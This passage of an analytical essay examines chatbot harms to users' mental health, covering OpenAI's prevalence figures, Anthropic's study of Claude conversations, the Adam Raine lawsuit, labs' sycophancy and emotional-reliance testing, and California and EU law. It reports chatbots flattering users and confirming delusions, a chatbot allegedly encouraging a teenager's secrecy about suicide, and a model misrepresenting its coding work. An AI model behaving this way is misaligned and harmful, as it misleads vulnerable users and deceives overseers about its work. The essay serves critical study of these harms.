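The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. The total is between 1.2 million, if the largest group includes everyone in the others, and just under 3 million, if nobody is in more than one group. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* said that millions of people a week were sending messages that suggested emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. With 800 million users, that is correct only if no more than about 400,000 people were in both groups.

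OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially and that it had to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases. When a condition is rare, even a very low false positive rate can greatly inflate the count. OpenAI did not publish its error rates, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose that 400,000 of the 800 million users, or 0.05%, show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that catches 80% of them would flag 320,000 people. If it also wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else, that would add about 240,000. The company would then count 560,000 people, the same number as in the table, and 43% of them would be false alarms. The estimate could also be too low, since some people in serious trouble never mention it to a chatbot.

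A bigger problem is that OpenAI's figures have no baseline. People had psychotic episodes and suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed, and a service with 800 million users will have many users who experience them. OpenAI acknowledged this, but it gave no rate for similar people who don't use ChatGPT, or for its users before they started. General health surveys are a poor substitute because they usually cover a longer period or rely on interviews, while OpenAI looked for signs in a week of messages.

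OpenAI counted 1.2 million people with "potentially heightened" attachment to ChatGPT. The product is clearly a cause of whatever attachment they have to it, since they couldn't be attached to ChatGPT if it didn't exist. But some of them may be no worse off for it.

OpenAI could have produced a better comparison by measuring how often signs of delusion or attachment appeared in each group of its A/B tests. That would have shown whether one version made these signs more common, even without knowing the rate among people who never use a chatbot. The October figures can't show this for the April update, because OpenAI took them from traffic after GPT-5 had become the default.

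A year later OpenAI reported that teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and that fewer than 2% talk to it for more than three hours straight (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). The average is reassuring about the typical teenager but nearly useless for finding the ones at risk, because even if 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for three hours every day, they would add only 3.6 minutes to the average.

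OpenAI also said that nearly half of teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes of seeing a reminder to take a break, according to a Reuters report cited in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures were working. Some of those teenagers would have stopped anyway, and only a comparison with users who saw no reminder could show how many.

### What Claude does in conversations that go wrong

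OpenAI counted users in trouble, while Anthropic's researchers looked more closely at what the chatbot was doing in such conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had AI models classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They rated "disempowerment potential" from none to severe, based on whether a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment, or take over personal decisions.

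The most common severe risk, found in 0.076% of conversations, was that the assistant could distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. A lab whose customers mostly write code can therefore have a low overall rate even if it does badly with users who ask about their relationships.

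Claude distorted users' beliefs more often by agreeing too readily with what they already thought than by making up facts, which it seldom did. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. In the worst conversations, Claude told people who thought they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED", and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Most of the conversations that risked distorting beliefs got worse as they went on.

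Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. Typically they sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The team thinks these figures are probably a lower bound, since people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

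The researchers say their rates are not precise. They report that more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that always confused moderate with severe would pass that test. Anthropic's 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% are also not directly comparable, because Anthropic counted conversations, OpenAI counted people, and they were looking for different things.

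The finding most relevant to release testing is that, among more than 500,000 conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs, but ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. People can object to a harm they notice, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy is grateful for the help. Williams and colleagues had found with simulated users that training on approval could encourage this kind of behavior, and these ratings show that real users approved of it.

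Problems also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the team could not say whether the models were responsible. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as models made fewer plain mistakes, fewer people may have rated ordinary conversations, which would make the troubling ones a larger share of those rated.

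### Evidence of benefit

Chatbots also help some people. Fang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which even short-term use reduced loneliness, and research suggesting that a chatbot can help prevent suicide. In the survey by Phang and colleagues, both heavy users of voice mode and randomly selected ones said that ChatGPT helped them cope with difficult situations. The survey relies on self-reports, as does the evidence that heavy use makes people lonely.

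The benefits may be largest for people with the fewest alternatives. About 25% of Claude conversations with moderate or severe signs of dependency involved users whose other support was absent, estranged or rejected. For someone with nobody to turn to, a chatbot may be much better than nothing, but it may also be one of the reasons they stopped contacting other people. A single transcript can't show whether the isolation or the chatbot use came first.

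None of this is a good argument for flattery. Cheng and colleagues varied friendliness and sycophancy separately, and only sycophancy changed how people judged their conflicts. This suggests that a lab could keep most of the warmth that lonely users value and still train the model to mention the other person's side. The fair comparison is with a more responsibly designed chatbot, as Knox and colleagues proposed.

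### Crises and deaths

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital, and three died. This count can't give a meaningful rate among ChatGPT's 800 million users. Reporters find only the cases that someone notices and is willing to talk about, so the real number is presumably higher. But with so many users, some will have a crisis while using ChatGPT even if it plays no part in causing the crisis.

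A transcript gives some evidence of a chatbot's effect on a user, because it shows whether the chatbot questioned or encouraged a belief and what it said when the user first mentioned suicide. But it can't show what the user would have done with a different answer, or with no chatbot at all.

The death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, shows how difficult it is to tell whether confiding in a chatbot keeps people from seeking help elsewhere. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If she would otherwise have told one of them, the chatbot may have deprived her of a chance to get help. But many people tell nobody, and she might have been one of them.

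Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. According to the complaint his parents filed that August, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in the fall of 2024 and later confided in it about his anxiety and then about suicide. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information that helped him plan his death, discouraged him from letting his family see warning signs, and offered to help him write a note. They also say that when he said he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother knew only the side of him he chose to show, while it had seen everything. By their account, OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but nobody stepped in.

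OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 court response, the company said that his full chat history showed ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times. It said that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had told the chatbot he had reached out to people around him without getting a response. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's consent, and had got around its safeguards. His parents allege that the chatbot itself suggested how to get around the safeguards.

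These accounts can largely both be true. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between, and what it says can still harm someone with a long history of suicidal thoughts. The allegations also combine two kinds of failure. One is giving self-harm instructions, which OpenAI's safety training already covered. The other is relational harm, which includes the reply about his brother if the complaint is accurate.

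### What the missing tests can account for

A missing test is to blame for a harm only if the model would have failed the test, the lab would then have held the model back or fixed it, and doing so would have left people better off. There is a fairly strong case that the missing sycophancy test led to users' few days of exposure to the April 2025 update, provided that OpenAI would have acted on a bad score.

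It is harder to judge whether a sycophancy test would have helped during the rest of GPT-4o's time as the default model. It would have helped only if OpenAI had set a demanding limit. If OpenAI had required GPT-4o to be no worse than its competitors, the model might well have passed, since Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy across the industry. Measuring sycophancy also isn't enough to prevent it. Anthropic had measured it since 2022, and its researchers still found Claude confirming people's delusions in December 2025.

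The most likely benefit of a strict limit on flattery would have been a modest one for many people, because chatbots would have told them more often that the other person in a quarrel might have a point. The experiments support this quite directly. They don't show that less flattery would have prevented psychotic episodes, although it seems plausible that a chatbot that questioned delusions would have made some episodes less severe.

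The number of people who show signs of psychosis or mania because of ChatGPT depends on how many would have shown them anyway, which nobody has measured. If 0.07% of weekly users show these signs, ChatGPT accounts for 80,000 people a week if the baseline is 0.06%, but only 8,000 if it is 0.069%. Both baselines are invented, and OpenAI's estimate is too uncertain to distinguish between them. Even the larger number would mean that six of every seven of these users would have shown the same signs without ChatGPT. A sycophancy test could have prevented only the part of the harm that came from flattery.

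Adam Raine died about two weeks before OpenAI released the April update, so the update can't have contributed to his death. A test for sycophancy in short exchanges might also have missed the replies his parents describe. The more relevant gap was in testing long conversations, where OpenAI later admitted that its safety training could weaken. If the company had tested for this before release and fixed what it found, he might have received different answers, but no test result could establish whether he would have lived.

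## How relational harms entered release testing after April 2025

OpenAI quickly kept one of its promises when it reported a sycophancy test in GPT-5's system card, published with the model in August 2025. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. But it still had no standard release test for emotional reliance, or for how a model answers someone who is losing touch with reality. It added both tests that October and explained in some detail how it had built them.

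### Turning a worry into a score

Most people would agree that a chatbot shouldn't make its users dependent, but it is much harder to decide whether a particular reply does so. OpenAI describes five steps for turning this concern into a test: define the problem, begin to measure it, validate the approach with outside experts, mitigate the risks, and keep measuring and iterating.

OpenAI first writes a taxonomy for each kind of harm, a detailed guide to what sensitive conversations look like and which replies are good or bad. The taxonomy for emotional reliance separates healthy engagement from signs of an exclusive attachment that crowds out the rest of a person's life. For example, a user might write that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. They may be joking, or they may not have spoken to anyone else for a week. In OpenAI's model answer, the chatbot thanks the user, says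 it is there to add to the good things people give them, not to replace those people, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

OpenAI measures the problem using test conversations, real traffic and user research. Worrying messages are too rare for traffic alone to be a good test, so the company also builds sets of difficult conversations that it can run on a model before release.

For validation, OpenAI drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped by writing ideal replies, analyzing and rating the models' replies, or advising on the general approach. OpenAI then used the taxonomies to train the model and changed the product, for example by expanding access to crisis hotlines. Finally, it reran the tests.

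### What the October scores measure

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, and published the results on October 27. The table compares three kinds of evidence OpenAI reported. The failures column is 100% minus the compliance scores.

| Subject | Compliant replies, August GPT-5 | Compliant replies, October GPT-5 | Resulting drop in failures | Drop in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Estimated drop in failures in real traffic |
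|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 89% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | 42% | About 80% |

A reply counted as "compliant" if another AI model graded it against OpenAI's policy and found it acceptable. In the blog post, OpenAI describes this as compliance with its "desired behavior". In the addendum to GPT-5's system card, OpenAI reports nearly identical scores for mental health and emotional reliance under its "not_unsafe" measure, which requires only that a reply break no policy. These are rather different standards, because a chatbot that answered a lonely user with a bland remark about the weather might break no policy without doing anything desirable.

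OpenAI also wrote the policy, chose the conversations and ran the grader. Clinicians reviewed its definitions, which is a real check, but they did not design the test independently. The company had good reason to write its own standard, because no accepted one existed for how a chatbot should answer a person who prefers it to their friends.

The choice of conversations exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI built the new sets around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Suppose two models each fail independently in 10% of conversations. If a tester keeps only the conversations in which the older model failed, that model will score 0% and the newer one 90%, although they are equally good. OpenAI's selection was presumably less extreme, and the company warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Its separate estimates from traffic avoid this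 particular problem and still show failures falling by 65% to 80%, so the improvement was probably substantial.

The clinicians saw a smaller improvement than the automated grader did. They reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the October model than from GPT-4o. Their judgment differed most from the automated scores on the two new subjects. The automated scores compared the October model with the August GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o, so the two sets of results aren't quite comparable. But if the August model was already better than GPT-4o, as OpenAI's staff believed, the clinicians should have seen the larger improvement.

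One possible explanation is that OpenAI used the same taxonomies to train the model and to grade it. A model can learn to meet the grading criteria without doing equally well by a psychiatrist's standards. OpenAI had made a similar mistake with thumbs-up ratings in April. A taxonomy written with clinicians is a far better training target than thumbs-up ratings, but a lab still needs people to check the model by a separate standard, as the clinicians did with their ratings.

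Clinicians also disagreed with one another. Two experts gave a reply the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. The strength of that agreement depends on how many replies they approved. Two people who each approve 80% of replies at random will agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 50% if they each approve half. Either way, a score of 97% can't mean that 97% of clinicians would endorse a typical reply. The grader is more consistent than the experts because it applies one company's written rules.

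OpenAI also reported progress on long conversations, where its safety training had weakened. It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them. The comparison it published covered conversations in which users ask for self-harm or suicide instructions. That problem was urgent after Adam Raine's death, but the result gives little evidence about whether a model becomes clingier by the two-hundredth message.

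### GPT-4o's withdrawal, return and retirement

Paying users still had access to GPT-4o while clinicians were rating it below its successor. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. It presented this as a simplification, since one system would now choose the model for each request. Some users were distraught. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, and the company did so within days.

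Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular AI models seemed different from, and stronger than, attachment to earlier kinds of technology. He said that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work was a mistake. This was a fairly direct acknowledgment that people relied emotionally on a product, and OpenAI responded by making it available again.

There was a decent case for restoring GPT-4o, since a gradual transition might have been kinder than an abrupt one, as with Replika. But OpenAI restored it only for paying customers. If OpenAI had been acting mainly to protect attached users from a sudden loss, it would have had the same reason to restore the model for free users. It also could not have consulted the new tests, because it had not yet created them when it launched the August 15 version of GPT-5.

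OpenAI later found a compromise. By October, it was rerouting sensitive conversations that began with other models to safer ones, so a user chatting with GPT-4o could be switched to a different model when the subject turned to suicide. This makes sense when a message shows signs of a crisis. It would help less with the man in the earlier example, who told his chatbot on a Friday that he would rather stay in and talk, because that message might not have looked sensitive.

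On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Altman had promised plenty of notice, but subscribers got about two weeks. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that it had built some of the warmth they liked into newer versions. That could still be several hundred thousand people, and those who had stayed for six months probably included some of the most attached users.

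OpenAI gave product reasons for withdrawing GPT-4o and for later retiring it, and it clearly brought the model back in between because users were attached to it. Safety may have played a part in private. Two weeks after the retirement, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) noted that a court had recently combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding. Such litigation would give any company a reason to stop offering the older model, but the timing doesn't prove that it influenced the decision. OpenAI never said publicly that it removed GPT-4o because the model had failed a safety test.

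### Testing with simulated users

OpenAI kept running the new tests. In December 2025, it said that GPT-5.2 scored higher than earlier models on tests for self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. In its February 2026 update, OpenAI announced evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. It also planned to let adults name a trusted contact, who would get a notification when the user might need support. This feature involves another person, which few chatbot safeguards do, but it can help only people who still have someone to name.

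Tests with simulated users fix a weakness in earlier tests of long conversations. In a static test, staff give the model a finished transcript and grade its next reply. Because the earlier replies are already written, the test can show whether the model recovers from a bad conversation, but not whether it would have led the user into one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes dynamic tests in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes. If the model flatters the user in its third reply, the user can become more grandiose in the next message, and the model then has to respond to that message.

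OpenAI ran these tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and reported that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three. Two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, performed about as well as the versions they replaced. The company calls the test conversations "extended", but its description of the method doesn't give their length.

OpenAI's scores for these conversations deserve some caution because they measure the share of replies that comply with policy. Checking every reply is better than checking only the last one, but one terrible answer in a 50-reply conversation lowers the score by only two percentage points. If each reply had an independent 98% chance of being safe, about 64% of such conversations would contain at least one violation. Real failures tend to cluster, so the true figure would probably be lower. For someone in a crisis, though,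 the share of conversations with no serious failure matters more than the share of acceptable replies.

Each simulated test also covers only one conversation. Emotional reliance can grow over weeks, for example when a model uses its memory of earlier chats to follow up on the user's divorce hearing. OpenAI has begun combining safety signals from several conversations, but the tests of this safeguard that it describes for Astra involve self-harm and violence.

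OpenAI separately tests the version of Astra for teenagers. It trains Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with users the company believes are under 18, or present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI reported that Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of its under-18 tests, including emotional reliance. It says the model shouldn't encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships with it.

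In late September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and follow up with people by text message, email and Slack. OpenAI added an appendix to the system card with extra tests for the risks of proactive, long-running work, such as malicious emails, exceeding the user's permission and evading monitors. The tests are thorough (in one, all 16,600 malicious emails from simulated attackers failed), but none covers emotional reliance. Most people will presumably use dots for errands, but an assistant that is always on and can write first is a new situation for a lonely user, and a test in which the user always starts the conversation can't fully represent it.

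### What Anthropic and Google report

Anthropic formally includes flattery in its safety program. Its Safeguards team leads the company's work on emotional conversations, and its post on protecting users' well-being covers both how Claude handles suicide and self-harm and how the company has reduced sycophancy. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said it had also reduced the model's tendency to encourage delusional thinking.

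Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. It also found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing ones. Measuring both is sensible because a model could get a perfect score on a flattery test by telling every user that their business will fail. A lab that looked only at that score would release an unpleasant chatbot and soon face pressure to reverse the change.

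The same month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 although they had regressed in some respects in discussions of suicide and self-harm. Anthropic said it had largely dealt with the problems by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service. This fix is quick and may work well there, but developers who build on the models write their own system prompts, so a companion app would not automatically get it.

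Results did not change dramatically with later models. Mythos 5.1 had mixed results on Anthropic's standard safety evaluations, which include user well-being, and Anthropic again found that safety instructions on claude.ai improved the model's behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes the model's results on mental health as comparable to those of Opus 5.

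Anthropic sells its newest model in two forms, Fable and Mythos, and Fable has the strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards that let the company offer it to everyone (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz's outline of the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) includes a chapter on safeguards and harmlessness, which covered user well-being in earlier cards. But Anthropic decides who gets which form by the risk of misuse, so vulnerable users get the same Fable as contented ones.

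Google publishes less on relational harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) lists automated safety results for text and image content, safety in several languages, tone, and unjustified refusals. It lists none for sycophancy, emotional reliance or delusions, though the tone test, which measures whether replies sound objective, may catch some gushing. Google says these are only some of its internal evaluations, so it may test for more than it reports.

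*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety and security report on the more powerful model of that name, goes into greater depth. It devotes about 15 pages to harmful manipulation, the misuse risk that Google added to its capability framework in 2025.

The table compares what the three labs report. They may run other tests internally.

| Lab | Sycophancy | Emotional reliance | Delusions | Length of tests | Grounds for stopping a release |
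|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reported for GPT-5 in 2025 | Yes, with a separate test for teenagers | Yes, under mental health | Extended simulated conversations of unstated length | Mentions a "safety bar" without giving a minimum score |
| Anthropic | Yes | No separate result in the Opus 5.5 summary, which covers user well-being | Listed in 2025 among behaviors it had reduced | Single replies and multi-turn conversations | No minimum for these harms in the Opus 5.5 summary |
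| Google | Not among the results listed for Gemini 3.8 Flash | Not among those results | Not among those results | Not stated for Gemini 3.8 Flash | Required thresholds for child safety, plus the capability framework |

Release schedules limit how long these tests can run. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the Gemini 3.7 Flash card August 13, 2026, and the Gemini 3.8 Flash card 20 days later, on September 2. The trial by Fang and colleagues lasted 28 days, which is still short for studying dependence. A lab that releases models this often can't wait for a month-long trial of every version, but it could run one on each major model and check smaller updates with simulations.

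### What outside assessors look at

OpenAI recruited its outside clinicians, and they worked within its process, so independent testing still depends heavily on academics outside the company. One such audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), cites the Raine family's legal filings for the view that the testing in GPT-5's system card was "woefully inadequate". It also finds little clarity about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users, aside from a few public reports by OpenAI and Anthropic.

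In late 2026, the labs began giving some outsiders much deeper access. Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's, and that Anthropic could not veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. METR is best known for measuring what models can do on their own, and Apollo Research for testing whether models scheme against their developers. Goodfire studies models' inner workings, and Transluce builds tools for examining their behavior.

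Any of these assessors could study flattery or reliance, and Transluce's tools seem well suited to it. But none of their specialties requires them to ask whether users have stopped seeing their friends, and it is unclear whether the agreed scopes include such questions.

Earlier outside testing mostly followed the capability frameworks. For Astra, OpenAI had the security company Gray Swan test whether hidden instructions could hijack the model, SecureBio test its biological safeguards, and four private companies try to get around its restrictions. Google came closer to testing for relational harm. Its report on Gemini 4 Argon includes independent external testing of harmful manipulation, which covers whether someone could use the model to manipulate people. That is related to whether the model makes its own users dependent, but the tests don't measure dependence.

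### Whether a bad result can stop a launch

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over behavior problems. This required measuring those problems first, which it has done well. It tested GPT-5 for sycophancy within about three months and began testing for emotional reliance two months later, although it had not specifically promised to. By 2026, it was testing whether Astra misled users about its work, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol had misrepresented its work on coding tasks four times as often as Astra.

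There is much less evidence that these tests can block a release. In October 2025, OpenAI described the new sets as part of its "baseline safety testing" for future models, but a baseline test can be required without the model having to pass it. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says that it runs its main safety benchmarks without extra safeguards to make sure the model's own behavior "meets our safety bar", which suggests that some minimum exists. But it describes the simulated conversations about mental health and reliance as having enabled continued improvements, which could also be said of a test that only tracks progress.

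OpenAI is more explicit elsewhere in the same document. Astra had to pass what the company calls "blocking alignment evaluations", introduced after the Hugging Face breach, before OpenAI made it widely available to its own staff. OpenAI can therefore make a test binding and say so, but it has not used comparably clear language about emotional reliance.

The October 2025 update shows how much discretion the promise leaves OpenAI. On a set of about 4,000 factual questions, the company found that the new model hallucinated 52% of the time, compared with 49% for the August version, and released it anyway. This was probably the right decision, because the update greatly improved how ChatGPT responded to people in distress, and the three-point increase in factual errors was small by comparison. But hallucination was the first item on OpenAI's list of launch-blocking problems, and without a published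 limit, outsiders can't tell whether the model passed the test or the company made an exception.

Other labs have also released models with worse scores. Anthropic launched Fable 5 despite the regressions on suicide and self-harm. Google DeepMind reported that unsafe responses across languages rose by 5.4 percentage points in Gemini 3.8 Flash, but said its manual review found that the failures were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. These decisions may have been reasonable too. A rule that no score may fall would stop nearly every release, because a new model is almost always a little worse at something.

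Google's treatment of child safety is a better example. Google DeepMind says, without giving the numbers, that expert teams set thresholds that a model must meet before launch and that Gemini 3.8 Flash met them. This commits the company to a minimum standard for a harm unrelated to weapons or hacking, so a binding test is possible outside the capability frameworks.

OpenAI may have kept its promise without outsiders knowing. If staff reject a flattering candidate and retrain it, the public gets a system card only for the version that passed, and the launch looks the same as if the first candidate had been fine. So the lack of a publicly blocked release isn't good evidence that OpenAI never blocked one. The company could answer much of the question by publishing the minimum score for each test and how many candidates fell below it.

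## How courts and lawmakers have treated the two kinds of harm

In the fall of 2025, California adopted two AI laws two weeks apart that separated the two kinds of harm much as the labs had. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers catastrophes involving the most powerful models, and SB 243 covers chatbots that can act as companions. Neither law requires a lab to test whether a model flatters its users or makes them dependent on it. The separation is weaker in court, where several states have cited teenagers' deaths and a hacking incident in the same complaints.

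### SB 53 and SB 243 compared

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). He signed SB 243 on October 13. SB 53 and most of SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. The table compares the text of SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) with that of SB 243 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025).

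| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evaded control | No general definition. The clauses address mistaking a chatbot for a person, suicide and self-harm content, and minors' exposure to sexual material and long sessions |
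| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the heaviest duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Anyone who offers Californians a chatbot that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions |
| Duties before release | Publish a safety framework and follow it. Summarize catastrophic-risk assessments for each new frontier model | Maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and publish its details |
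| Duties after release | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Refer suicidal users to crisis services. Remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours. Report to the state each year from July 2027 |
| Enforcement | Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation | Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

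SB 53 lets the attorney general sue a large developer that breaks the framework it wrote for itself, but the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk. OpenAI could owe up to $1 million for breaking a commitment on biological weapons in that document. Releasing another flattering update would not violate the law, because OpenAI promised to block such launches in a blog post about ChatGPT's personality rather than in its framework.

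One clause in SB 53 requires developers to report a "loss of control" of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even if there is only one victim. The law doesn't define "loss of control." A lawyer might argue that it covers a chatbot that ignores its safety training and encourages a suicide. That argument seems weak, and it would be even harder to make about a chatbot that flatters people because its training rewarded flattery.

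SB 243 comes closer to addressing relational harm, at least in its stated purpose. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* analysis (2025) describes the bill as addressing "emotional manipulation risks", particularly in how chatbots respond to suicidal thoughts. The enacted text deals much more with suicide than with manipulation. The man who stopped answering his brother is an adult, knows he is talking to software and never mentions suicide, so almost nothing in SB 243 applies to his conversations. If he were 16 and the company knew it, he would get one reminder to take a break, at the end of his three hours. By OpenAI's figures, few teenagers talk to ChatGPT for more than three hours without stopping, so the required reminder would seldom appear.

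SB 243 probably covers ChatGPT, even though OpenAI doesn't sell it as a companion. The law applies to systems capable of meeting a user's social needs, and it exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that it applies to anyone who makes a covered chatbot available, so a small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model has the same duties as a lab.

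Legislators had considered stricter requirements. An earlier California Legislature analysis describes a version of the bill with regular independent audits and an annual count of how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. The bill as introduced also required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from encouraging more engagement. The final version includes none of these provisions. Operators will instead report how many crisis referrals they issued, and a low number could mean either that few users were in danger or that the chatbot failed to detect those who were.

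In one respect, though, SB 243 is stricter than SB 53. It bars operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a suicide and self-harm protocol, although the chatbot doesn't have to reach any particular score. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it considers its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, but leaves the decision to the developer.

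### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would repeat California's division at the federal level. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues in July 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk is almost the same as SB 53's, including the threshold of 50 victims and the requirement that the harm come from a single incident.

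The bill would require much more of developers than SB 53 does. Large developers would need an annual independent audit, and the very largest would have to hire a federally licensed organization to assess their safeguards continuously. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a company that defied a suspension order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. The Secretary couldn't suspend a model over flattery or emotional reliance.

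The sponsors also want to replace state rules on catastrophic risk, including SB 53, with what the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* calls a uniform national standard. States could still enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, along with rules that protect minors from AI harms. Most consumer protection suits and SB 243's protections for minors would therefore survive.

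State rules that protect adults are a little less secure. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to report safety incidents, including the "material failure of a safety mitigation". That phrase isn't limited to catastrophes. If a state required labs to report every case in which their safeguards failed a suicidal adult, a lab could argue that the federal law overrode the requirement. A court might well read the clause more narrowly, since the rest of the bill concerns catastrophic risk.

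The FRONTIER Act may not become law, so the question may never arise. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees, both on July 23. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to President Trump's opposition to regulation.

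### Harmful manipulation in the EU's code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models looks like an exception to the pattern. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four specified risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

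The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behavior or beliefs by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. It can work through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, and the code emphasizes influence that builds over several exchanges and that people can't reasonably detect. Some of this fits a flattering chatbot quite well. ChatGPT talks to a large population and adapts to each person, and the woman who asked about her employer's press releases didn't realize it would have agreed with her anyway.

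The words "strategic" and "targeting" make the case difficult. Nobody at OpenAI set out to convince her of anything, and a reward signal that happens to favor agreement is hard to call a strategy. The case would be stronger against a company that knew a persona was making people dependent and kept it because those people came back more often. Even then, emotional reliance would not fit the wording well, because someone can depend on a chatbot without holding any distorted beliefs.

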